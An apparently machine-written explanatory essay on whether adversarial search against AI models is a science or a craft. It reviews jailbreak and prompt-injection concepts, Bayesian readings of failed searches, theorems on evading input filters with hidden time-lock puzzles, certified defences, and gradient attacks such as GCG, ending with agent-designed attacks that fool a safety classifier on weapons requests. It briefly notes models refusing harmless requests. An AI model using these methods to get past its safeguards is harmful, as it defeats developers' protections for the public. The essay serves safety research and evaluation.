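# Is Adversarial Search over Model Inputs a Science or a Craft?

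## What adversarial search is and what would make it a science

Adversarial search means trying many inputs on an AI model, by any method, to find one that makes the model misbehave. AI companies search their own models before release, academic researchers search published models and defences, and people who want the forbidden output search any model they can access. Testing a system by attacking it, with people, programs or both, is called red-teaming.

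A successful adversarial search produces a harmful output and the input that caused it, which leaves little to dispute. A null result, where the search ends without a working attack, is much harder to interpret. The model may not have the kind of flaw the searchers were looking for, or they may have missed it. How well anyone can tell which is true depends on whether adversarial search is a body of transferable methods that yield predictions or a skill that belongs to particular people.

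### Inputs, attacks and safeguards

A language model takes a sequence of text as input and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In a chat product, this one sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any web pages, emails or files that the product has fetched. The format does not guarantee that the model will treat one part as a command and another only as information.

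A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its makers tried to prevent through training or filters. The attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in material the model will process to divert it from the user's task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, which subvert the designer's intentions, from injections, which subvert the user's. An injection may leak private data, delete files or send emails without the user's authorisation. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

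A safeguard is anything that blocks harmful use of a model. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of the red-teaming literature, sorts safeguards by when they act. At training time, developers change the model itself, using worked examples and human ratings to teach it to refuse harmful requests. At inference time, while the model runs, they leave it unchanged and add standing instructions to its input or use separate classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs. These added components are easy to swap, but they slow the system down and can miss subtle attacks. Training handles intricate attacks better, but it weakens the model's other abilities somewhat. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), because they contain the word "kill".

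To succeed against a product with all these layers, a single input must get past the input classifier, overcome the model's own training, and produce a response that the output classifier allows. The target of an attack may be a bare model or a whole system, and an attack that works on the bare model can fail when the same model is behind classifiers.

### The search loop

Every adversarial search repeats four steps. The searcher proposes an input, observes the response, scores how close it comes to the forbidden behaviour, and keeps or changes the input based on the score. Nasr and colleagues also fit attacks of all kinds into one four-step loop. Lin and colleagues instead divide automated attacks into the set of inputs that the search may try, a goal, and an operation that turns one candidate into the next.

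Suppose a model refuses a request outright, which scores zero. A reworded request gets a vague answer, which scores slightly higher, so the searcher keeps that wording and varies it. After twenty rounds, the response may contain what the model's developers meant to prevent, or the budget may have run out.

Someone or something has to do the scoring. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that the judge marks as successful. For a set of n requests it is

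attack success rate = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

where each I is 1 if the judge counts a success on that request and 0 if not. The formula hardly varies between studies, but the rule for I does. Lin and colleagues found that some researchers look for stock phrases of apology and others ask a language model to decide. Many automated searches also chase a stand-in for the real goal, such as a response that opens with agreement, because a narrower goal makes for a shorter search.

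The main families of search differ in the feedback they use. Gradient attacks use the model's weights, the numbers set by training, to calculate which small changes to the input look likely to raise the score fastest. Fuzzing and random search change the input more or less blindly and use the score to choose which changes to keep, an approach modeled on software testing, where testers feed a program mutated inputs until it crashes. Language-model attackers also use the wording of the response, with one model reading the target's reply and writing the next attempt. Human attackers use the wording too, along with whatever else they know or guess about the target. Real attacks mix these methods. For example, Nasr and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidates from the best of the old ones, and used a language model to suggest the mutations.

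Access to the target model limits which search methods can be used. A white-box search can use the target's weights and gradients, while a black-box search can use only its responses, which are often text alone but sometimes include the probability the model gave each token. A gradient attack needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the target.

Some tests leave out the last step of the loop. For example, a static attack set is a fixed list of attacks collected before the test, and it doesn't change in response to the target. In an adaptive attack, the searcher designs or adjusts the attack for the specific defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks with a generous budget make a convincing test. They fully or substantially broke all twelve defences they tried, with attack success rates above 90% for most. The majority of these defences had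 looked almost unbreakable in their designers' own evaluations.

Adversarial search once looked much more like a science than it does now. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard problem for image classifiers, in which an attacker could shift each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 and succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. Gradient methods found worst-case images better than people could. With language models, any text is a permissible input, harm is a matter of judgement, and gradients are less effective because text comes in discrete tokens. The paper describes attacks as having become "increasingly ad-hoc and human driven". It recommends that researchers who want to understand the problem, rather than warn of a present danger, return to small, formal sub-problems.

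### Four tests of a science

In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot assess computer security research against standards from the philosophy of science. They identify three minimum requirements for a science. Claims must be consistent with one another and with the observations, including inconvenient ones. It must be possible to describe evidence that would prove the claims wrong. And theories must make predictions, with the range of correct predictions growing over time. Password advice is one of their examples of failure. From the late 1970s, experts recommended mixing in capitals, digits and symbols, assuming users would then choose nearly random strings. Hardly anyone tested this for three decades, and when researchers did, they found that the rules didn't have the predicted effect.

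With some additions, that list yields four tests for adversarial search:

1. It works without particular people. A competent stranger who follows the written method gets much the same result.
2. It predicts unseen cases, such as a new model or a new kind of request.
3. It measures on a common scale, so that a figure from one study means the same in another.
4. Its users know its detection power, which is the probability that a search finds a flaw if one is there.

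The requirement that a method work without particular people is the old demand for reproducibility. Herley and van Oorschot cite a 2010 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that security researchers had no generally accepted way of reporting experiments so that others could repeat them. The requirement of prediction comes directly from Herley and van Oorschot's list. Requiring a common scale goes further than they do, since they warn against imposing numbers where no meaningful measure exists. A field can manage without a common scale, but then nobody can tell whether this year's model is harder to break than last year's.

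They also complain that attack researchers often show that something is possible without saying which belief it calls into question. Breaking a system that everybody already thought breakable teaches little. An attack is worth more if people had believed the system was secure, or if it changes what defenders must do.

Detection power addresses a problem found throughout security. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Protection has to hold into the future, and years without a break don't rule out one tomorrow. One successful attack therefore refutes the claim that a safeguard is enough, but nothing can refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, because that would require a system that lacks the safeguard and is known to be secure. As a result, evidence can justify adding a safeguard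 but can never justify removing one on the grounds that it is unnecessary.

So a null result cannot prove that a model is safe, but it can still be evidence. According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have exposed it as false if it were false. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, split this severity requirement into two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and they would very probably have agreed with it less well if it were false. They use the example of an exam, where a high mark is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if a student who hadn't would be extremely unlikely to score as high. The same mark on an easy exam would show very little.

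A null result always meets the condition of agreement, since finding nothing is what one would expect from a model with no flaw. The severity of the test therefore depends on the search's detection power, which is whether it would have found a flaw if there were one. Mayo and Spanos add that severity depends on the claim as well as on the test and its outcome. Ten thousand failed attempts by random search may severely test the claim that random search on that scale will seldom break the model, but barely test the claim that a skilled person could not break it in an afternoon.

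### The case for craft

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, think this is the wrong test. They answered Herley and van Oorschot directly, and their main objection is that falsification belongs to an older philosophy of science that later work has largely modified or rejected. Astrophysicists study supernovae, and palaeontologists study extinctions by meteor, without being able to cause them. Both rely on structured observation, which includes case studies and natural experiments as well as controlled trials. By that standard security research is already a science, and a careful case study of how one person broke one model would be part of it. The useful question is why the field's results are so often unsatisfactory.

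Some writers doubt that even the established sciences rely on written method. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to explain how, or while believing a wrong explanation. *An Example of the Good Life*, a London Review of Books essay on his work, extends the point to chemistry, which apprentices learn as they would cooking or carpentry, by watching and doing. If that is right, red-teaming's dependence on skilled people does not disqualify it as a science, and requiring a method to work without particular people is too strict. A fairer test would let a stranger serve an apprenticeship before trying the method.

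A red-teamer can become very good at breaking models and remain a poor judge of what it means when she fails to break one. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. A red-teamer can learn which attacks work, because she sees at once whether an attempt succeeded and can try again. She has much less chance to learn when a failed search means there is no flaw, because nobody can tell her whether she missed one unless a colleague had planted it or a later attacker finds it. This is mainly a problem for her null results, since other people can check her successes without sharing her skill.

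### What a null result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the problem into arithmetic. Let p be the prior, the probability before the search that the target has a flaw of the kind in question, and let d be the detection power. Assume too that the search never reports a flaw in a sound model, which is reasonable if someone checks each apparent success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did. Then

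P(flaw, given a null result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that a flaw exists and the search misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no flaw exists.

How often a null result comes from a flawed model depends on the search's detection power and on how many models are flawed. If 500 of 1,000 models are flawed and the search has 90% detection power, it catches 450 of them and misses 50. It also finds nothing in the 500 sound models, so 50 of the 550 null results, or 9%, come from flawed models. With 20% detection power, the search misses 400 flawed models, and the share rises to 400 of 900, or 44%, only slightly below the 50% of models that were flawed to begin with. If detection power is 90% but 950 of the 1,000 models are flawed, the search misses 95 of them and there are only 50 sound ones, so the share is 95 of 145, or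 66%.

| Prior probability of a flaw | Detection power | Probability of a flaw after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 20% | 94% |

If a model probably has a flaw, then it probably still has one after a good search finds nothing. Lowering that probability from 95% to 10% would take a detection power of about 99.4%.

Mayo would read the table differently. She distinguishes severity, which measures how well a test has probed a claim, from how probable the claim is. On her account, "this model has no flaw" passes equally well in the rows that end at 9% and 66%, because the search was equally capable in both. She generally doesn't give a hypothesis a prior unless the quantity in question has a frequency of its own. AI models may meet that condition, since one can count how many earlier models turned out to have a jailbreak, although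 deciding which earlier models resemble the new one takes judgement. Her article mainly criticises the Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses, but its warning about selective reporting also applies here. If a company runs five searches and publishes only the one that found nothing, the detection power of that search no longer describes what the company did.

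On either account, a null result means little without the detection power, which is the probability that the search would find a flaw if one existed. Bayes' rule also requires the prior, which is the probability, before searching, that the model has a flaw. Both numbers depend on what counts as a flaw. A model is at least as likely to have some jailbreak as to have a universal one, and a search may be good at finding one kind of attack but rarely find another. Theory and the record of earlier models are evidence about the prior. Tests with planted flaws are evidence about the power, as are defences that one team judged sound and another team broke. The following sections try to estimate both numbers.

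## What theory says about whether harmful inputs exist and can be found

Theory mainly helps estimate how likely a model is to have a flaw before anyone searches for one. It addresses whether a harmful input exists, whether a filter could block every such input, and whether a searcher could find one within a budget. The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose a developer builds a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a specific random string of 60 characters. A harmful input exists, and a filter with a copy of the string could block it, but a searcher without the string could try prompts for a lifetime and find nothing. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how such a flaw might arise when a company hired to build a machine learning system plants a backdoor and sells the key.

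### How a prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

The best-known argument that harmful inputs exist in ordinary models comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a probability distribution over text. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then assume that the distribution is a mixture of two parts:

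P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The mixture has an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved component, P₊, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. A model trained on both abusive and courteous web pages might contain something like this mixture, and safety training would then make α very small.

A prompt changes the weights. If its text is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the model's continuation will mostly follow P₋. Wolf and colleagues make two further assumptions about the ill-behaved component. Its average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt, and it stays distinguishable from P₊, so that each additional sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β or more. The theorem then guarantees, for any small ε, a prompt that pushes the model's score below γ + ε. The number of sentences required is

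(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm, shrinking it through training lengthens the required prompt only slightly. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds 13.8/β sentences, which is fewer than three if β is 5. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 and that log 1/α is between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With ε at 0.1, the required prompt is then one to seven sentences long. Other protections also only lengthen the prompt. If the developer places well-behaved text before the user's input, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the system generates n responses and picks the best, the attacker needs an extra (log n)/β sentences.

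Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model, so the experiments used a stand-in. The team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to display a bad trait, such as disagreeableness, then sampled text from the copy and fed it to the original. The original began to display the trait after about three sentences, close to the length implied by the fitted values of α and β. In the same measurements, β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to trigger.

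Real models may not satisfy the assumptions. The theorem requires a component of fixed weight that keeps misbehaving however long the text runs. Giving every string some tiny probability, as language models generally do, is not enough. A model that had a fixed chance of permanently returning to good behaviour after each sentence would contain no such component. The theorem also concerns only the score of the next sentence. An unpleasant opinion fits in one sentence, but dangerous technical help may take pages, during which the model could go back to refusing or get the facts wrong. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that some prompt will make a safety-trained model say something bad, but weaker reason to expect that some prompt will produce accurate, usable help with a serious crime.

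### Hiding a request from a filter

A developer who can't remove a behaviour from the model can try to filter out the prompts that trigger it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on this approach when the filter has much less computing power than the model. Filters usually do, because one as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

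The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take at least a set amount of computation to solve. In the 1996 version that Ball and colleagues use, the maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solver must square r, keep the remainder after division by n, and repeat with the result, for t squarings in all. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Squaring t times raises r to the power 2^t, and the maker, who knows p and q, can get the same answer faster by replacing that huge exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

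For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. A real puzzle uses very large primes and a t chosen so that the model can finish the squarings but the filter can't.

A long random number in a prompt would look suspicious, so the attacker in the proof hides the puzzle in ordinary prose. Language models choose their words with random draws. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then has a language model generate an innocent-looking prompt, with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random draws. The target in the proof recovers the draws from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle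 cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

Theorem 1 states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that there will seemingly always be a way past whatever protections developers build. That goes further than the theorem, which shows that harmful prompts for some model can evade every fast filter, but not whether this is true of any model on sale.

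The theorem doesn't apply to a filter as strong as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues reply that developers would then have to align the filter, and might as well use it in place of the model. That is a fair objection to building such a filter, but it doesn't prove that the filter would fail. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the model's internals, where the decrypted request must appear at some point for the model to act on it. The later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's, along with access to its architecture and weights. The proof shows that a filter without these can fail, but not that a filter with them would succeed.

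Screening the model's answers is harder to rule out. Ball and colleagues have a theorem against output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that subtly steers a company away from clients with certain characteristics. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. If a hidden request got past the input filter and produced a bomb recipe in plain English, an output filter could therefore still catch it.

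### What a certificate guarantees

Some defences come with a proof that no successful attack exists within a defined set of inputs. Such a proof is stronger than a failed search for attacks, because it covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tried. It is difficult to make the set large enough to matter.

Checking a neural network exactly is feasible only for fairly small ones. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reviewed the exact methods, none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Their alternative, randomized smoothing, leaves the network alone and changes how people use it. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. A small adversarial change barely alters the mix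 of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the top answer has probability p_A under noise of strength σ, and the runner-up has p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ at 0.5 and a 90% to 10% majority, R is 0.64. The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability instead of certainty.

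On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of images at radius 0.5, but on only 12% at radius 3.0. The extra noise needed for the larger radius also cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. A radius of 1.0 allows a thousand pixels to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. The standard attack problem that Rando and colleagues describe allows every pixel to change by that much. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a distance of at least 7, more than twice the radius of 3.0.

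Text allows a simpler kind of proof. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from the incoming prompt in every permitted way, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt whenever the filter would flag the original.

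The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the same system correctly passed 97% of safe prompts. The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 20-token prompt and up to six added tokens, the filter must check 7 versions if the additions are all at the end, but 60,460 if they can be anywhere. Even with a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens. The certificate covers only added tokens, so it does not apply if an attacker rewords the request or splits it over several messages.

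Smoothing can also cover substitutions, but only a few. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified a harm detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41, but only for changes in a suffix. Their formula for a detector that sees randomly masked text shows why the numbers are so low. If the system hides each token with probability 0.9, it hides all of d changed tokens with probability 0.9^d. The detector is sure to see the same text as it would without the attack only when all of them are hidden. Even if the detector scored a perfect 1 on the masked original and needed only 0.5 to raise an alarm, the guarantee would hold for six changed tokens (0.53) and fail for seven (0.48). Chen and colleagues prove that nobody can improve such a bound without knowing more about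 the detector than its average score.

Other recent work either relaxes the guarantee or narrows what the attacker may change. SmoothLLM, an early defence that scrambles characters in several copies of the prompt, had a certificate that assumed an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, since attack success declines gradually as more characters change, and replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from known attacks. The new certificate is more believable, but it depends on future attacks being as fragile as the known ones. *CluCERT* (2025) proves a bound for text classifiers when an attacker can replace a limited number of words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats part of the input as fixed, randomly deletes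 pieces of the rest, and trains the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama-3, this reduced the success of gradient attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model scored 94.1% for usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, and the proof covers only prompts within a set number of changes. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses whole conversations, where an attacker has far more room.

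### From existence to the effort of a search

One objection to the impossibility results is that worst-case constructions reveal little about typical systems. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, since no developer would train a product to look for puzzles in its prompts and obey what it found inside. They answer with a precedent from cryptography. Programmers regarded a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain, as a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when a thief used it to take more than $60 million. Ball and colleagues also found that simple encoding helps harmful requests get past small commercial filters, without any special construction in the model. Both are reasons to take the mechanism seriously, but neither shows how common it is. The objection about worst-case constructions is weaker against Wolf and colleagues,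 whose theorem covers every model that meets their assumptions, though how closely real models meet them is disputed.

So theory should raise the prior in Bayes' rule, most of all for the broad claim that a model has some harmful input. It helps very little in estimating detection power. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. A blind search would succeed within minutes if one in ten of them worked, but would almost certainly fail if only one did. A proof that a harmful suffix exists is consistent with both cases.

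Wolf and colleagues come closest to closing this gap, because they also prove that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from P₋ will work. But a searcher needs access to P₋ or a good imitation of it. Their own imitation required the target's weights, and someone who can make a copy of the model behave harmfully has little need to jailbreak the original. In the model that Ball and colleagues construct, the effort needed to find a harmful input depends entirely on what the searcher knows. Ordinary prompts almost never trigger the harmful mode, so a tester could send millions of them without triggering it, while an attacker who knew the design could succeed on the first attempt.

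Experiments show a similar dependence in real models. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B behind a filter that rejects unnatural-looking text. Their full search succeeded on 99.3% of 50 harmful requests, so harmful inputs existed for nearly all of them. A shorter search succeeded on 88% when it optimised against the model and filter together, but on 8% when it optimised against the model alone. A version that used gradients to choose tokens succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Against defences that add randomness, even the full search failed on 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues doubt that these defences are that strong, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request means. They think the noise mostly hampers the search, and that many harmful inputs still exist but weren't found.

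## Experiments with gradient attacks

Gradient attacks come from work on images, where a failed search is much better evidence that a model is robust than it is for text. The usual image attack takes little compute, gives nearly the same result every time, and doesn't depend on skill at guessing what will fool a model. Researchers have spent years trying to build an equally dependable attack for language models.

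### The image attack

A digital image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets more wrong. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point near the original image and repeats one update:

x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇L)]

The attack changes the value of every pixel in the image x by a small step α in the direction given by the gradient ∇L. The projection Π then reduces any change larger than the allowed maximum to that maximum. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this as the standard benchmark attack.

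*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how much the attack's success depends on where it starts, running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at very different altered images, but their final losses were almost the same, with no outliers, so one run does nearly as well as the best of 100,000. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that there might be a few altered images with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

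More computation also helped the attack only a little. One of their networks, trained on attacked images of handwritten digits, classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly. An attack of 40 steps reduced that to 93.2%. Taking 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, fifty times as many steps in total, reduced it only to 89.3%.

The choice of attack mattered far more. An older method takes one large step instead of the many small steps used in projected gradient descent. Some networks trained against the older method learned to withstand it but remained defenceless against projected gradient descent. Anyone who tested those networks with only the one-step attack would have found no failures, even though the networks were badly flawed.

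### Why text is harder

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, but can't move a word 1% of the way towards another word. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the attacker can still calculate a gradient. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in those numbers, which almost never produces another token's embedding, so the attacker has to jump to a real token that may be far away. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a search for tokens that models mishandle, points out that the approximation behind these methods is most accurate close to the starting point. Wording also has irregular effects, since replacing an ordinary phrase with a synonymous one can turn a refusal into an answer.

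In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used text and image attacks to try to make chat models begin their replies with abusive language. The better of their two text attacks could change 30 tokens and succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid such output. Projected gradient descent on images succeeded every time against every image-reading model they tried. One of those models, Mini GPT-4, uses Vicuna to write its replies, so the image attack worked on much the same language model that the text attacks usually failed on.

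This comparison doesn't prove that a harmful text existed, because an image can give the language model numbers that no sequence of tokens would produce. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless blamed the failures on the text attacks, which had also missed solutions that brute force could find. They conjectured that a better attack might succeed, and one appeared the following month.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

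Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the attack that most later work builds on, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Carlini and Nasr were among the authors. GCG adds a suffix, usually a nonsensical one, to a harmful request and keeps changing it to make the model more likely to agree. It minimises a token-forcing loss:

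L = −log p(target phrase, given the request and the suffix)

The target phrase is the start of a reply that agrees to the request and repeats it. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7 as the probability the model gives that phrase rises from 1% to 50%. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun.

To calculate a gradient, GCG represents each token in the suffix as a row of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. The gradient with respect to this "one-hot" row estimates how the loss would change if each other token took that place. In the main experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, and GCG shortlisted the 256 most promising replacements at each position, for a total of 5,120 swaps. It picked 512 of these at random, ran the model on each to get the true loss, and kept the one with the lowest loss. It repeated this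 process for 500 steps, calculating a new gradient each time.

The run tests 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even trying every one-token change to a single suffix would take 640,000 tests. The attack can work only if the gradient produces a shortlist better than chance.

The gradient does guide the search, though only roughly. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of 640 shortlisted tokens with their ranking by true loss, and the agreement was 0.044, where 1 would be perfect. One reason, according to *TAO-Attack* (2026), is that GCG's ranking favours tokens far from the current one, even if they lie in a poor direction. When *Faster-GCG* penalised distance, the agreement rose to 0.285.

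*ADAPT* (2026) looked at a wider range of tokens, using the same estimate to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The top-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the useful swaps, but a token's position within the middle of the ranking made almost no difference. The gradient can therefore produce a useful shortlist but can barely rank the tokens on it, so GCG depends on the 512 true tests to do that. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the gradient with a prediction of it, which needn't be exact because the method still uses the true loss to choose the final swap.

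GCG confirmed the conjecture about better attacks. It got Vicuna-7B to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 56. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones with the Llama model. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, reached 35%. Both methods use gradients in a similar way and run the same number of tests per step. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position before it looks for a token to swap in, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. The team described this change as "seemingly minor" and its effect as surprisingly large, so they learned its value by trying it.

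### What the equations leave open

The loss, the gradient and the exact test of each candidate are ordinary optimisation, but choosing the target phrase takes judgement. Targeting one complete harmful answer would ignore other wordings the model could use. Targeting only an agreeable first word might produce a suffix that makes the model drop the request and do something harmless. Zou and colleagues chose a phrase that repeats the request because it worked best. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed phrase with an objective based on a judge's scores of the model's own sampled responses.

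Its appendix also lists smaller decisions in running GCG, such as which characters the suffix may contain, the loss at which to stop, and whether to reject token sequences that would change if converted into text and back. The last decision matters when the attacker can only enter text.

Other researchers can still repeat the attack, since its settings can be written down and copied. But a failed attack is hard to interpret, because a different phrase or a longer run might have succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, who re-tested twelve defences, call gradient attacks on text unreliable.

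### Transfer to other models

A suffix found on one model often works on others, including models whose weights the attacker can't see. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two families of small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them with 388 requests on the commercial models of 2023. A request counted as a success if any suffix worked, and the success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The team suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

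Some of the results would have been hard to guess. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%. Longer optimisation kept improving the loss on the source models, but after a certain point the suffixes transferred less well. Human skill also helped. One team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, after which nearly all of them worked.

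Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, have since found some regularities. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Similarity of meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in how well suffixes transferred. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

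The better predictors involve the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Suffixes transferred best if they pushed the model's state strongly away from refusal. Requests that activated the refusal direction less to begin with were easier to jailbreak. When Ball and colleagues built these findings into the search, its success rate rose, which is better evidence than the correlations alone. The findings can be used to partly predict how gradient attacks will perform on unseen cases, but only by someone who can read the model's internal activations, which an outsider attacking a commercial product usually can't do.

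### Coding agents that design attacks

If the choices that the equations leave open required rare judgement, a program would struggle to make them well. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026; first released in March and later revised) gave those choices to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. The agents' task was to improve the algorithm that searches for attacks. They started with the code and scores of 33 earlier methods, published between 2019 and 2026. In each round, an agent studied the results so far, then programmed a new variant and ran it to get a score. All methods had the same suffix length and compute budget, measured in arithmetic operations, and the team scored the finished algorithms on targets that the agents hadn't seen.

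One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The attacker tried to make it label harmful requests as safe. On 40 unseen requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best agent-designed method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

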